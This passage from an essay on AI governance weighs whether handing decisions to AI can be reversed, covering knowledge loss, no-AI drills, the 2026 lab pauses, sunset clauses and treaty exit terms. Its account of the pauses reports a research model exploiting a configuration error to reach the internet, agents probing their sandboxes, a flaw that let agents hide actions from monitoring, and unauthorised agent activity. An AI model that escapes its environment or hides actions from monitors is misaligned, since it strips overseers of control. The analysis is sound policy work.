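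The first reason applies only if AI systems hold power of their own and might refuse, but the other two could apply even if every system always obeyed. For example, a ministry could order the AI that pays benefits to stop, and it would, but nobody would then pay them.

Knowledge may also be hard to rebuild because it depends on many people learning at once. In a mathematical model by Acemoglu et al. (2026), people's efforts to learn add to a stock of general knowledge that benefits everyone. Accurate AI advice improves people's decisions but gives them less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their efforts, general knowledge eventually vanishes, although everyone still gets excellent personal advice. Better ways of sharing human knowledge make this collapse less likely. The model shows that such a collapse is possible but doesn't estimate how close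 any society is to one.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes the term "reversibility threshold" for the point at which institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise through their normal procedures. Beyond it, rebuilding would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would find it rational. Nobody knows where this point is for a court system or an electricity grid, and the paper leaves it as a question for research.

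Moon and Boudreaux, who proposed counting decisive coalitions, therefore advise organisations to measure whether they could restore human decision-making. This would require maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. The most direct measurement would be a drill. For example, a benefits office could handle one week's claims a year without AI and publish how many it finished and how many it got wrong. If the drill left a larger backlog every year, the office would know that it was losing the ability to return to human decision-making. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

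### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI halted training aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused only its riskier training environments for several weeks.

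OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before resuming on 1 October, the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and the company then fixed them.

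The public learned of the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

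These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop training when it wants to, but not that anyone else could have made OpenAI stop or kept it from starting again. Stopping also didn't undo what the agents had already done, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

A government can also halt or delay some AI models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings, as Fortune (2026) reported. The United States can therefore interrupt the use of a model that an American company has already released, though most of the people affected live elsewhere and have no vote on whether it does.

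In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories want these tools to exist before anyone decides whether to use them. That is the right order if the tools take years to build, but having them would not settle who may make that decision.

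Individual companies have a reason to wait for such tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company that pauses for a year might lose its lead, while an 11-day pause does it little harm.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as ANI reported. Embedded evaluators would help people notice problems sooner, but they could not order a company to stop unless someone gave them that power. Nothing announced at the November summit between Trump and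 Xi would let the two countries pause together.

### Reversal needs a decision too

The ability to take power back is useless if humanity has to decide together to use it and cannot. In that case, reversibility loses its apparent advantage of requiring less than collective control. The German soldiers of 1940 could have removed Hitler if all of them had tried, but this gave them no control over him.

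A defender of the proposal could reply that many delegations can be undone without a collective decision. A hospital, for example, can go back to human schedulers on its own. That is true where the hospital bears the costs and gets the benefits. But in the invented economy of ten firms, an owner who reverses her handover alone loses money, so the owners need an agreement even though each handover is reversible.

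Agreeing that something must end is sometimes easier than agreeing on what should replace it, as when nearly everyone is dying of the same faulty medicine. But the three blocs can't agree to end licensed development without choosing between a pause and no restrictions.

Perhaps the blocs could decide in advance, while they still agree. A treaty might require every laboratory to stop, without a further vote, if inspectors found that a model had copied itself to outside computers. This would be an improvement, because people can often agree on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. The blocs would still have to make one collective decision, to adopt the rule, and someone would have to enforce it.

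Reversibility is therefore not a complete account of control, but the objection does not refute the weaker claim that if people lose the means to reverse course, no later decision can help them, however well they make it.

### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law or a delegation on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Supporters of a delegation must then organise a majority to keep it, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to organise a majority to end it. This could help with gradual disempowerment, where people may never have a particular reason to object.

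A sunset clause benefits whoever prefers the outcome if nobody acts. Suppose the blocs have adopted licences that expire after five years, and vote on renewal by majority. If expiry means a pause, A and C will let the licences lapse. If it means unrestricted development, A and B will renew them. The person who drafts the clause can therefore determine the outcome five years ahead, which is a form of agenda control. A sunset clause on a pause would suit the laboratories, since B and C prefer unrestricted development to a pause and could simply let it expire.

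The United States has lost protections in this way. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years and let the ban lapse in 2004. In contrast, when 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The agencies that used the powers had strong reasons to argue for them, while most of the people under surveillance didn't know they were being watched. Companies that sell AI systems to governments would presumably argue for renewal as persistently as the agencies.

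A renewal vote is also a formality if there is nothing to go back to. Legislators will always renew a benefits system if the alternative is paying no benefits. Worse, the vote may make the delegation look more legitimate than it is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* makes this criticism of official registers of objections, which can encourage institutions to delegate more aggressively because the institutions seem to have listened. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring the office to complete a week-long drill without AI before each renewal. If it failed, the law could allow only a short extension, during which the office had to retrain its staff.

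### When reversal should be difficult

Some things should be hard to undo. A right that a majority could withdraw at any time would give people little security, even if the majority never withdrew it. In Pettit's terms, they would enjoy it only by the majority's permission. Some withdrawals can also become permanent because they take away people's power to reverse them. If a majority took away a minority's vote for a year, the minority could not vote to get it back. A rule that protects people's ability to reverse other decisions should therefore be especially hard to reverse.

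A right to leave a treaty quickly can deter others from signing it. Suppose C agrees to dismantle its data centres in return for access to B's AI systems. C would need two years to rebuild them. If B can leave the treaty at three months' notice, C could spend 21 months with neither the data centres nor the access, so C would be foolish to sign. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets members withdraw at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

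An irrevocable promise would be dangerous too, because the blocs might discover that they had banned something harmless or permitted something lethal. They could instead require two years' notice before anyone revokes it. B could then still change its mind, but the others would have time to respond and C could rebuild.
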